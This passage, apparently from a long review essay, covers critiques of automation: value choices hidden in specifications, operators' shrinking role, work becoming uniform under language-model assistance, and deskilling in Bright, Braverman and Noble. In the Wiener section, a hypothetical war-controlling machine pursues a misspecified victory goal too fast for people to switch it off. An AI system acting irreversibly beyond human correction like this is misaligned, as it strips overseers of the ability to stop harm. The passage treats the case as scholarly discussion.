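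An invented example shows how choosing between options involves a judgment about values. One way of running the unit earns $10,000 a day and sends smoke over the nearby houses for an hour. Another earns $9,000 and makes no smoke. Under manual control, the shift foreman might choose the first on a windy day and the second when the wind drops, or after a complaint. A computer can make the choice only if it is given a price for an hour of smoke. At $500 it will choose the smoky setting, which is then worth $9,500 against $9,000, but at $2,000 it will choose the clean one. Whoever enters that price decides how much the neighbours' air is worth, though in the program it will look like any other constant.

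Such a constant can determine whether the plant has an operator. In the earlier comparison of fires with needless shutdowns, the operator was worth keeping only if a fire was more than about fourteen times as bad as a shutdown. An engineer who specifies a ratio of ten therefore removes the operator, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about people.

Some designers said openly that their equations were policy. Jay Forrester, the engineer behind the computer that became the model for SAGE's, later described factories, cities and finally the whole world as sets of equations, which Noble quotes him calling "the statements of system policy". Others, such as Ellis Johnson, a pioneer of operations research, denied having any power. Johnson wrote that the field "must not accept any direct authority or responsibility for action", which he meant as a guarantee of impartiality. But if Boguslaw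 was right, an analyst who chooses which options to compare already has some authority over the result, so Johnson's rule removes only the analyst's responsibility.

One good answer to part of this criticism is that turning a value into a specification may make it easier to challenge, provided that people outside the design team can see it and know what it means. A neighbour, a union or a regulator who obtains a program can dispute the price it puts on smoke, whereas nobody can inspect a night-shift foreman's habits in the same way.

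Limiting operators' discretion probably isn't always harmful, either. Few passengers would want an air traffic controller to be free to put two aircraft in the same block of airspace. Engineers limited operators' choices long before computers, whenever they decided where to put a valve. Users also often recover some of the discretion that a system's designers left out, as the anaesthetic teams did with their "normal" screen.

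The argument is weakest in its claim that the power goes to the designers. Noble thinks engineers owed their influence to the military and industrial institutions that paid them and told them what to build. He writes that SAGE employed most of the country's programmers and pioneered the division of labour in programming, so the people writing the specifications for operators were themselves doing subdivided work to somebody else's plan. He quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought computers had mainly protected existing political and social institutions from pressure to change. Decades earlier, the economist Thorstein Veblen had wanted engineers to take over industry from businessmen, but Winner reports that Veblen saw no sign of them organizing to do it.

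This evidence suggests that automation moves decisions from the control room to the specification, and that the designer's employer usually makes the final decisions about it. Lewis Mumford similarly described automation in 1964 as freeing the powerful from depending on people who might disobey. A designer may still have a lot of power over details that nobody else looks at, such as the price of an hour of smoke.

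### Wiener and the speed of machines

Norbert Wiener worried that operators would have too little time to intervene. As Hong summarizes it, his article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (*Science*, 1960) began with game-playing machines that learned from experience. They had "a certain degree of thinking and communication" and could go beyond the limitations of their designers. Wiener then imagined such a machine controlling the button in a nuclear war. It might achieve victory as its program defined it, at the cost of human survival. The machine would act so quickly and irrevocably that people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

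Wiener's example contains two dangers. The first is that the machine has the wrong goal, because the people who wrote its rules left out some of what they cared about. The price of smoke is a small version of the same problem. The second is the machine's speed. People have a chance to notice and stop a slow machine with a bad goal, but Cooley quotes Wiener as warning that human criticism of machines "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

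The warning about speed can be put in terms of *s*, the chance that a person rescues a failure. An operator has to notice a problem, work out what it is, and act before the harm occurs. If there isn't time, *s* is zero for that failure, however skilled the operator. The pilots in the 1951 report had to react to a tilted horizon, which takes much less time than working out why a computer has done something strange. If a controller adjusts a valve every second and an operator needs two minutes to make sense of an odd reading, the controller makes 120 adjustments in the meantime.

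This matters when no one can undo the adjustments. In a slow chemical process, the two minutes may result in some spoiled product, but in Wiener's war they result in a missile launch. SAGE's officers had time to call up another display or query a track because the bombers they faced took hours to arrive. Against missiles that would arrive in minutes, an equally good officer would have had much less chance of catching a mistake.

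Speed is also a common reason for automating a task, as in Price and Pulliam's procedure. Wiener and the engineers therefore agreed about the facts but drew opposite lessons from them. If nobody can criticize the machine in time while it is running, people have to do so beforehand, when they decide what goal to give it and whether to build it. Operators usually take no part in those decisions. Wiener's argument thus strengthens Boguslaw's, since it leaves the designers and their employers as the only people able to correct the machine in time.

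Arthur Samuel, who had written a well-known program that learned to play checkers, published a refutation of the article in *Science* the same year. In Wiener's nuclear example, the machine causes the disaster by carrying out its instructions. A common objection to such warnings, that a computer only carries out the instructions people have given it, therefore does not answer his case. It would count against a story in which the machine develops ambitions of its own.

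The subtitle of Mortimer Taube's *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, points to nearly the opposite of Wiener's fear that machines would play their assigned game better than people could. If thinking machines are a myth, the danger to a defence system is that its planners will rely on machine judgment that does not exist. Both concerns are reasons to keep a person in charge, but a machine cannot be too capable and too stupid at the same task, so critics who raise both have to say which tasks each applies to.

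Wiener had no accident to cite. His war machine was hypothetical, and most process computers in 1960 still printed advice for an operator who had time to read it. His argument has held up better as a forecast, because refineries later connected their computers to the valves. But the figure of 70 or 80 percent doesn't show that operators had become unable to intervene. Their ability to do so would depend on how fast each process moved and whether the plant had a way to switch back to manual control.

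### Hoos and the complete model

Unlike Boguslaw and Wiener, Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, could draw on observations of designers at work. In 1964, according to Noble, Governor Pat Brown of California asked the state's aerospace companies to apply their methods to public problems. They offered systems analysis, in which an analyst models a whole system and uses the model to compare the costs and effects of possible courses of action. Hoos followed the studies as they happened. In *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*, Hoos (1967) presented her early findings to the American Astronautical Society, an audience with a professional interest in the subject. NASA had paid for part of her research.

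The first four studies dealt with crime, waste management, mass transportation and information storage. The crime study had a deadline of six months, and a fifth study, on social welfare, had nine. Companies filled their proposals with accounts of their work on space missions. On a five-man team, one engineer might become "chief of socio-economic studies" and another a "demography specialist", though their knowledge of the field came at best from an undergraduate minor. The state could test a rocket part against its specifications before paying for it, but a study had no such standards, so the company fulfilled its contract by delivering the report on time. If the client was disappointed, the company could call the report a first approximation and suggest another contract.

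Hoos's main criticism was about objectives. She cited Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a leading figure in systems analysis, who wrote that RAND had never begun a major study with satisfactory objectives already defined. The analyst therefore helps to choose the objective, as well as which alternatives to examine and which variables to include. "Whose cost becomes whose benefit is not a matter of indisputable accounting", she wrote. In a transport study, for example, two analysts could both calculate correctly and still favour different services. One who tries to minimize the average journey time will probably favour fast lines from the suburbs, while one who tries to help people without cars reach a hospital will favour slow local buses.

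This is the same problem as the price of smoke, but Hoos had seen it in actual contracts. A refinery operator is trained and paid to work in the system and can join a union or leave. A family on welfare has not agreed to be part of it and has fewer ways out, so a bad objective may do more harm before anyone corrects it. Her findings about welfare and crime also do not carry over directly to control rooms, where people agree much more closely about what counts as a good result.

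Hoos took from Boguslaw a test for deciding where the method could work. Before designers can rely on a complete mathematical model of a real system, they have to be sure of three things:

- They have correctly predicted the range of situations in which the system will have to act.
- They have correctly predicted the states that the system itself can be in.
- Mathematical techniques exist that can solve the model.

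She thought that designers of missiles and rockets could meet these conditions, but analysts of social problems could not, because too many of the important variables were impossible to measure or even identify.

She overstated how well rocket designers could predict a system's situations and states. If they had predicted all of them correctly, the Bomarc and the X-15 would presumably have had far fewer problems on their early flights. Rockets and welfare programmes do differ, partly in what happens after a failure. Engineers can usually tell that a rocket has failed, find out why, and change the next one, whereas people may never agree on whether a welfare programme has failed.

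The three conditions also help to determine whether operators are expendable. If designers could meet all three for a refinery, and the controller worked, an operator would have nothing to contribute. Wherever designers fall short, the plant will sometimes be in a situation that nobody planned for, and an operator may be able to deal with it. This is probably the most useful part of the 1960s criticism, because an engineer can investigate whether a particular plant meets the conditions instead of relying on a general faith in people.

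An incomplete model does not always call for an operator. A fuse protects a house against short circuits that no electrician foresaw, because it cuts the power whenever the current is too high, whatever the cause. Many plants can likewise shut themselves down safely before anyone understands what went wrong. An operator helps in unforeseen situations only when stopping is dangerous or expensive, as it is in an aircraft, and when the operator has a reasonable chance of working out what to do. Boguslaw's conditions describe when a designer's predictions might not cover a situation, but they don't show that an operator would handle it any better.

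Hoos called definite answers premature and said she did not mean to dismiss all quantitative techniques. She had good evidence about how companies won the contracts and what they delivered, but less about whether the studies led to worse decisions than the state would otherwise have made. State officials also choose objectives, often without writing them down. Her point about deference is easier to accept. Programmers used to say "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a computer's results are no better than its data. Hoos reported a new version, "garbage in, gospel out", for officials who would not question a result once a computer had produced it.

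The analysts California had asked to redesign its public services were engineers from large companies, and she was never sure whether they had been anything more than "a highly programmed component" of those companies. The state's contracts gave them an independence they did not have in their ordinary jobs.

### Engineers who wanted people in the system

Many engineers and the psychologists who worked with them considered a common vocabulary for people and machines an achievement. In a 1957 paper quoted in *Selected Presidents Addresses*, from the professional society for human factors (HFES), Taylor wrote that psychologists working on machines had begun "to pull together the psychological and physical sciences". That vocabulary could help designers fit equipment to people, as with Craik's gunner.

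Two researchers in the American space programme, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, went further and proposed joining the person and the machine. In 1960 they coined the word "cyborg" for this hybrid. Hong reports that they hoped it would leave an astronaut in a highly mechanized spaceship free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Boguslaw's designers also planned to hand tasks to machines, but their aim was to reduce what people were responsible for. Clynes and Kline wanted machines to handle the routine so that people could attend to everything else.

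Cooley argues that well-meaning designers could end up removing people because engineers generally think a good design reduces uncertainty. A person's judgment is hard to predict, so in a narrow description of the system it counts as uncertainty, and the best design appears to be the one with the least human intervention. Cooley replies that people's ability to handle uncertainty makes a system more robust. This is close to Jordan's view that people and machines are complementary, and the X-15's record supports it. Cooley's explanation of how designers think is plausible, but he supports it with argument rather than a survey of designers.

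His best example on the other side is the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock, who saw two ways of using computers to help people design control systems. One was to break the work into a sequence of simple choices, with the knowledge of experienced designers built into the program, so that someone with less training could do it. Rosenbrock called this kind of approach "a loss of nerve, a loss of belief in human abilities". The other, which he followed in a program he built, was to give experienced designers better tools. An engineer could judge from the program's displays how stable a proposed system was, how fast it would respond and how sensitive it was to disturbances. If the result was unsatisfactory, the displays suggested how to improve it, and the engineer decided what to change.

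Rosenbrock's program proves that designers had a choice, which the other critics could not show. A company choosing between the two approaches would also want to know which produced better control systems, and what it would cost to keep training people to read the displays. Rosenbrock's program protected the designer's skill, but an engineer could use that skill to design a controller that left the plant's operator with almost nothing to do.

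## Whether automated systems make people behave and think alike

Operators who keep both their jobs and their skills may still lose the freedom to work in their own way. Many critics in the 1950s and 1960s expected this. Hong notes that the sociologist C. Wright Mills called people in mass society "cheerful robots", and Boguslaw's designers, who decided in advance which responses a system would accept, were building part of what Mills feared. Taken together, the critics' arguments describe a mechanism with five steps:

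1. An automated system needs predictable inputs. A refinery computer that calculates yields from hourly samples works badly if one shift takes samples only when the foreman is worried.
2. Managers standardize the procedure, so every shift takes samples on the hour.
3. The company hires and trains people who fit the procedure, and passes over the applicant who likes to experiment.
4. The system records departures as errors. An operator who takes an early sample because a pump sounds wrong appears in the log as someone who broke the schedule.
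5. Operators stop using their judgment, since it earns them nothing and may earn them a reprimand.

A plant can limit how far it standardizes. It can standardize its sampling and still hire people who like to experiment, or it can ask operators to log a reason for each departure from procedure and have an engineer read the reasons. Without those reasons, the engineer can't tell whether an operator departed from procedure because they heard something in the pump or because they forgot the time.

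### Mumford and Ellul

The historian and critic Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, traced the pressure to conform back to the fourth millennium BC. By "technics" he meant tools and the way people organize work around them. Democratic technics is small-scale production that depends mainly on human skill and animal energy, in which the craftsman or farmer stays in charge even when using a machine. It is weak but adaptable and durable. Authoritarian technics puts the system at the centre. It began when kings organized thousands of people into armies of labourers and soldiers. Mumford considered these armies the first standardized machines, and described the people in them as "specialized, standardized, replaceable, interdependent parts".

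Such machines were powerful but unstable, because their human parts could refuse to work. Farming villages resisted, and even the Roman Empire found it expedient to leave them a good deal of local autonomy. Mumford thought automation had finally ended the system's dependence on people, whom he called "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms". "Servomechanism" was an engineering term that the Air Force colonel had applied to SAGE.

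This claim doesn't fit easily with the five steps, because a system that no longer depends on people has little need for uniform workers. Mumford answers that it still needs people as consumers. It offers everyone food, transport, medical care and entertainment, a "magnificent bribe", on condition that they ask only for what the system supplies and accept it in standard form. Automation would then reduce the pressure to conform at work and increase it at home. Mumford offered no measurements of either effect, and he called his essay a warning rather than a prediction.

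He also made small-scale work sound freer than it probably was. One of his examples is the pottery of fifth-century Athens, which shows no sign of a ruler's orders. But people can recognize an Athenian vase at a glance because its potters followed shared conventions, so custom can make people alike even without a central system.

His example of resistance is the astronaut John Glenn, who took manual control of his capsule in 1962 when its automatic controls malfunctioned. Glenn is an odd choice for an argument about conformity, because NASA had selected him by strict common criteria and trained him for almost three years, and he still used his own judgment when he needed it.

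The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954). He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in a factory, an office or a school. He argued that once people know the most efficient method, personal preference becomes only a whim, and nobody has a real choice left. Hong quotes his conclusion that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy".

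The problem with this argument is that efficiency depends on what people want, including the price they put on smoke. Even after a company sets that price, two methods may be about equally efficient. Ellul's claim, taken literally, also fails if even one operator departs from the computed guide without consequences. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* argues that it is unjust and superficial to call Ellul a doomsayer, and presents him as asking whether people can truly deliberate about the future when the choice seems rigged in favour of technical advance. On this reading, he was making the more defensible claim that people face a strong pressure they might still resist.

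### The case for standard procedures

Suppose starting a refinery unit takes twenty steps, and an experienced operator working from memory remembers each one 99% of the time. The operator will remember all twenty in only about 82 of every 100 start-ups. If a checklist raises the rate for each step to 99.9%, that number rises to about 98. These figures are invented, but they show why skilled people use checklists for work they know well, because a small chance of forgetting each step adds up over many steps. The X-15 crew who restarted a power unit too early in the sequence made roughly the kind of error that checklists are meant to prevent.

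Standard procedures also help people learn. If four shifts start the unit in four different ways and one batch comes out badly, nobody can tell whether to blame the method or the crude oil. If all four use the same method, the cause is probably something else. An operator with a better idea can also show that it is better by comparing it with the standard method.

The drawback is that all four shifts now make the same mistakes. If the standard method slowly damages a valve, no shift is doing anything different that might reveal the damage. Uniformity is therefore most useful where people already know the right answer, such as the order in which to open valves, and least useful where they are still looking for one. A checklist can also require operators to look at a gauge but leave them to judge what the reading means.

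### Software that directs and software that suggests

Software that manages workers comes closer to making people behave alike than most process computers did. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner shows a worker which item to fetch, times the trip and adds the result to a rate that a supervisor can see. Frederick Taylor's scientific management used a stopwatch for similar purposes, but a scanner can time every trip of every shift. A worker who stops to straighten a leaning stack of boxes looks slow, because the rate doesn't include the reason for the delay.

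But the scanner's records would be poor evidence of conformity. If the software chooses the route, identical routes show only that workers follow instructions. Two people who each fetch a hundred items an hour look the same in the log, even if one also helps new colleagues and the other leaves boxes in the aisle. A field test would have to observe what the software doesn't score, before and after its introduction, and compare the results with a similar warehouse without it. Because a worker can obey every instruction while thinking the arrangement is stupid, the test would also have to treat behaviour and thinking separately.

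Data-science contests on the website Kaggle provide field evidence about a looser system. Kaggle sets a task and scores every entry but lets entrants choose their method. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared entries within contests from 2019 to mid-2026, a period in which programmers began using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The literal text of the code grew more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that the approaches did.

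Entrants converged even on trivial choices. Programmers often give a random-number generator a starting value, or "seed", so that they can repeat a result, and almost any number will do. More and more entrants chose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Programmers had been making the joke for years, and language models seem to have spread it.

### Writing with a language model

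Most of the direct evidence on whether automated systems make people think alike comes from experiments in which some people write or invent things with a language model and others work alone. Researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate how similar the embeddings in each group are to one another.

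de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effects from 19 studies and found that AI use made people's output more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. That is small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen text written with AI would have a higher score than one written without it about 59 times in 100.

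The effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport, rather than list uses for a paperclip, according to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). Some individual results are much larger than the average. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites, as the extreme case, a reanalysis in which only 6% of the toy ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* adds that ChatGPT users working independently often described their overlapping ideas in very similar language.

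What the model contributes also matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through their most boring class. One group worked alone. Another first saw five metaphors from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A third group invented their own metaphors, and the model only suggested ways to explain them. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the others its group wrote on the same topic.

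| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Metaphors became clearly more alike when the model supplied them. When people supplied their own, Dong and Yakura found no significant difference from working without AI (*p* = .516). The explanations in that group did become more alike, however, so the model made the wording more similar without detectably changing how similar the ideas were, much as Burtch found with code. Without AI, non-native speakers' work was more varied than native speakers', but the difference was too small to detect once the model supplied ideas. The experiment does not establish that non-native speakers lost more variety than native speakers did.

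These writers were free to reject the suggestions. Raters who knew nothing about the AI scored metaphors from the group that saw suggestions three or four points higher out of 100 for fit and explanation. A writer who wants good marks therefore has a reason to accept help that makes the whole group's work more alike. The critics of the 1960s mostly worried about systems that require conformity, but here the reward of higher marks is enough to encourage it.

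Using a second AI assistant may reduce the tendency of assisted writers to have similar ideas. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed short essays by 247 people. The average similarity of their ideas was 0.735 without AI and 0.748 with one assistant (*p* = .033). It was 0.737 with two assistants, which ran on different models and were told to comment on different aspects of the essay. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .065), and the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of assigning different roles. More people with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused.

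Some experiments have found more variety with AI. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, concluded that introducing AI ideas may increase the diversity of a group's ideas without making individuals more creative. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, had 503 people guess hidden words. In the group games, each new player saw the best guess from the round before. In some of these games, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played about half the rounds without the people knowing. The people in these mixed groups made a larger share of unique guesses than people in all-human groups.

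The mixed games as a whole were still less varied than the human ones because the model repeated itself so much. On average, 58% of the guesses in a mixed game were unique, compared with 37% when the model played alone and 86% when one person played a whole game. But the mixed groups also scored best, and some convergence is a sign of success in a game with a single right answer.

### Similar texts and similar minds

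Embeddings can also make writing seem to converge when it hasn't. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments on another forum changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, traced most of this contrast to the length of the comments. Longer texts got higher similarity scores whatever they were about. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so their similarity score, which had been falling, levelled off, and the statistical test treated this as a jump. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained.

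Randomized experiments are less exposed to this problem. Liu and Shu also re-analysed 293 stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received story ideas from AI. Stories by writers who saw one such idea were still more alike, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 in the original paper. Liu and Shu also examined twelve studies that follow texts over several years, including Burtch's, and could not verify that any of them had adjusted its similarity scores for length. These studies therefore need more caution, including both Burtch's failure to find convergence in approach and other researchers' reports of it.

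All these experiments test what happens when many people receive suggestions from the same source. This resembles giving them a standard procedure, except that writers were free to ignore the suggestions. The researchers did not choose writers for their willingness to follow suggestions or count departures as errors. A single session, often of twenty minutes or less, also could not show whether people stop using their own judgment, which researchers can test only by taking the assistant away.

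*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied 61 students in a seven-day experiment and a follow-up 30 days later. The students' gain in creativity disappeared without ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect, though Dolan notes that this part of their analysis relied on a small group of studies.

Lasting similarity doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped thinking for themselves. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare it to fixation, in which examples that people have seen limit their later ideas. The students may have remembered similar suggestions. Giving them a new task on which those suggestions were useless would help to separate the two explanations. If their ideas were still unusually similar, it would be more likely that they had lost the habit of thinking independently. The equivalent in a refinery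 would be to switch off the computed guide for a few months and see whether the four shifts began to run the unit differently again.

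## How redesigning jobs removes skill from them

Operators who all follow the same computed guide may still have decisions to make, but a company can redesign a job to leave its holder almost nothing to decide. Around 1960, few experts expected automation to have this effect. Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and their co-authors argued in the influential *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960) that new technology required increasing skill and responsibility.

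### Bright's seventeen levels

James Bright of Harvard Business School had already come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Starting in 1954, he studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems then running, including a Ford engine plant, a bakery, a coal mine and a small oil refinery. He ranked machinery on 17 levels, from the bare hand to machines that correct their own actions, and charted what the operator had to contribute at each level. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) describes his results in detail.

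| Levels | What controls the work | Skill the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker, by hand or with a tool | Rises |
| 5–8 | A mechanism that still depends on the worker | Some skills rise, but the total falls |
| 9–11 | A machine that at least signals its own needs | Mostly falls |
| 12–17 | A machine that adjusts its own action | Falls steeply, often to nothing |

Bright argued that mechanization first raises the skill a job requires and then lowers it, a curve he called a "hump" in skill requirements. His example was a metalworker. Shaping metal with a file takes a practised hand. A power tool that the worker still guides calls for new dexterity, closer attention and more technical knowledge, so the metalworker has to become a machinist. Once a mechanism guides the tool, the worker mostly starts the machine, feeds it and inspects the output, and a less skilled "machine operator"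 can often do the job. At the highest levels of mechanization, the machine also does the inspecting.

Bright suggested that the curve described the average experience, and he allowed for exceptions. More complicated equipment sometimes required more knowledge, though he thought the reverse was more common. He presented his conclusions to three or four hundred industrialists and to audiences of perhaps three thousand people, and reported no strong challenge except over the skills of maintenance workers. Managers know whom they hire, but they may not know everything those people do, as with the technicians who prepared the "normal" screen in the operating theatres. The curve also covers only the person running the machine, and a factory whose operators need less skill may employ more electricians.

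Bright wrote for managers and did not object to automation. In 1966 he warned a national commission that employers who demanded more education than a job needed would raise their costs and cause resentment.

The sociologist Robert Blauner also described a rise and fall, but in alienation, the feeling that one's work is meaningless and outside one's control. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), he argued that alienation had been low among craftsmen, peaked on the assembly line, and was falling as industries automated. His strongest example was continuous-process work, as in a chemical plant. Operators there were responsible for a whole process instead of tightening the same bolt all day, and they could move about and set their own pace while the plant ran smoothly.

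Bright's and Blauner's curves could both be right, because responsibility is different from skill. A night watchman with the keys to a bank vault has a great deal of responsibility but may need very little skill. Responsibility was one of the few items on Bright's chart that did not clearly fall at the highest levels of mechanization, and it was what Blauner thought process workers had regained.

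Blauner relied heavily on questionnaires, in which most industrial workers said they were satisfied. People may answer that way because they expect little from a job, and Blauner himself described the typical worker as "probably satisfied and self-estranged". In an introduction to a later edition of Braverman's book, John Bellamy Foster contrasts these answers with a 1973 report in which a US government task force found significant numbers of workers dissatisfied and blamed this for absenteeism, strikes and poor-quality products.

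### Braverman's argument

Braverman, a lifelong socialist, had worked as a coppersmith, pipefitter and steel-layout worker before he became a publisher. He accepted Bright's findings and tried to explain them.

His explanation starts with the employment contract. An employer buys a person's time, not a fixed amount of work, so how much work the employer gets depends on what happens during those hours. If only the machinist knows how long a cut should take, the machinist can set the pace, and the manager can't tell careful work from slow work.

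Managers therefore have a reason to collect the machinist's knowledge. Frederick Taylor spent years experimenting with cutting metal and had the results put into slide rules. A planning office could use these to work out the right speed for a job and send the machinist an instruction card, so planning became a separate job from machining. Cooley quotes Taylor as writing that any improvement the worker makes on the instructions "is fatal to success". Elsewhere, Taylor wanted managers to test workers' suggestions, but the office would decide whether to adopt them.

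Once the planning is separate, the employer can divide up what remains. Adam Smith had argued that workers who repeat one operation become quicker at it. The mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that dividing the work saves money even if nobody becomes quicker, because the employer no longer has to pay a skilled worker to do the easy parts. Suppose a shop employs four machinists at $30 an hour, but only a quarter of their work needs a machinist. The shop pays $960 for an eight-hour day. If it keeps one machinist for the hard part and hires three operators at $15 an hour for the rest, without buying any new machines, it pays $600 for the same output. Three of the four jobs now require little skill.

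New machines carry the process further. Braverman thought their common feature was "the progressive elimination of the control functions of the worker", which pass to a device that management controls from outside. In meatpacking, one machine projected an image of each carcass on a screen, with a pointer showing where to cut, so fewer workers needed to know this themselves. Factory-made doors came already hung in their frames, and a carpenter could install six to ten of them in the time it once took to hang one. But a carpenter who did this work became "a doorhanger" and was no longer a carpenter. Braverman also quoted Craik's model of the operator as an example of how engineers had learned to see workers.

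He blamed the drive for profit rather than the machines. In his view, that drive determines how a company organizes work around a machine, and competition forces even a reluctant employer to follow the others. Under different ownership, he thought, the same people might learn both to run the machine and to plan its work.

The example of the four machinists shows a difficulty with this argument. A cooperative selling in the same market would also be tempted to save $360 a day, although its members would have no boss who wanted to control them. Public ownership did not remove the temptation either. In 1918 Lenin, who had earlier condemned Taylor's system, urged Soviet factories to study and teach it. A defender of the argument could answer that Soviet planners, under pressure to catch up, were copying methods developed for capitalist factories. That may be so, but it leaves open whether managers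 remove skill from jobs to gain control or because skilled labour is expensive. To separate the two motives, a historian would need a case in which managers rejected a method that preserved skill and cost no more.

### The machinist and the tape

In *Forces of Production*, a history of machine tools, David Noble described two ways of automating a lathe or milling machine that engineers developed after the Second World War. In the first, called record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine could then repeat those movements to make copies, so its program came from the machinist's skill.

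The other method was numerical control. A programmer in an office described the part in numbers, and a computer could turn the description into a tape of instructions. Cooley explains that the programmer used a limited set of symbolic commands to define points, lines and surfaces, and had to build every tool movement from these. The person at the machine could load the metal, start the tape and watch.

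General Electric built a record-playback system in the late 1940s but did not pursue it for long, while the US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at MIT. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because record-playback would have left machinists in charge of the program. Braverman quotes Thilliez, a French engineer who introduced numerical control at Renault, as writing in 1967 that it "separates the intellectual work from the work of execution", and that this was the most profitable arrangement.

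But numerical control had some technical advantages over record-playback. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that a machinist could hardly cut by hand, so record-playback would have had no good performance to record. A programmer could also correct a mistake by changing a number, whereas with record-playback the machinist might have to cut the part again. Noble's case is therefore stronger for the simpler parts that most machine shops made. Even for those parts, record-playback never spread widely enough to allow a fair test, which would compare costs in similar shops using each method. Thilliez's remark doesn't settle the question either, because he gave separation and profit as a single advantage.

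Numerical control didn't take all the skill out of the shop either. A tape can't detect a dull tool or a hard spot in a casting. Somebody at the machine has to hear the change in the sound of the cut and slow the machine down, whether or not this is in the job description. A manager who believes that the tape does everything may hire someone who doesn't know what to listen for.

### Have jobs lost skill overall?

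Some of Braverman's critics accepted that employers remove skill from particular jobs but denied that this was true of work in general. They objected first to his examples. Bakers, cabinetmakers and typesetters had old crafts to lose, but there was no earlier craft to compare with a computer programmer's job in 1970. A historian who follows old trades will therefore find mostly losses of skill, even if new trades are making up for them.

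MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. These jobs tend to require scarce expertise and to pay more. In 1987, the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* predicted that the skill jobs require would neither rise nor fall uniformly.

Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, objected that Braverman might have misread Marx. Marx had written that modern industry needs people who can do many kinds of work. Braverman took him to mean that capitalism would prevent such workers from developing. Adler thought the text could also mean that employers' need for adaptable workers slowly raises skill under capitalism itself, and that deskilling is real but local and short-lived. He pointed to the enormous growth of schooling since Marx's death.

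Schooling is doubtful evidence of the skill a job requires, because employers may ask for a diploma that the job doesn't need, a practice Bright had warned against in 1966. Adler claimed only that the available data made his reading plausible enough to discuss. He also noticed that many automated jobs combined long training with boredom, so whether such a job counts as skilled or degraded would depend on whether it is judged by its training or by the experience of doing it.

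The sociologist Paul Attewell thought much of the dispute came from disagreement about what skill is. In *What Is Skill?* (1990), he observed that activities such as walking through a crowd or holding a conversation are extremely complex, yet hardly anyone calls them skills because nearly everyone can do them. People sometimes use "skill" for what is difficult and sometimes for what is rare. If a job stops requiring a rare skill but remains difficult, a researcher who looks for rarity will record deskilling, while one who looks for difficulty will not.

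Braverman's defenders have a good reply to the claim that new jobs make up for the old ones. They point out that average skill can stay the same even when most jobs become less skilled. Suppose the four machinists each needed four years of training, and the shop replaces them with a programmer who needs ten years and three operators who need two years each. The average is still four years, but three of the four jobs now require less skill, and people who lose their trade gain nothing from the programmer's longer training.

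Braverman's defenders can also point out that the optimists' evidence was often worse than his. He cites two researchers who collected more than 500 titles on automation and work and found that the overwhelming majority were speculation based on general impressions, a few conversations or a handful of other people's cases. He also remarked that many people called it a relief from useless knowledge when typesetters no longer had to know how to hyphenate words and space out lines, but nobody had named the knowledge typesetters acquired in its place.

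However, the reply about averages replaces the claim that work as a whole loses skill with a claim about how skill is distributed. Nobody can check the new claim by studying one trade at a time.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, studied 303 occupations that cover nearly all civilian jobs in the United States. They start from the fact that a job is a bundle of tasks requiring different levels of expertise, and that the worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. When a machine takes over a task, the effect on the job depends on which tasks remain.

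Some invented scores illustrate this. Suppose a bookkeeping job consists of copying figures (2 points of expertise), adding columns (2) and finding out why two accounts don't match (8), for an average of 4. If a computer takes over the copying and adding, the average rises to 8. A stockroom job consists of counting boxes (1), shelving them (1) and calculating prices (7), for an average of 3. If a computer takes over the prices, the average falls to 1. The computer does arithmetic in both cases, but arithmetic was an easy part of the bookkeeping job and the hardest part of the stockroom job.

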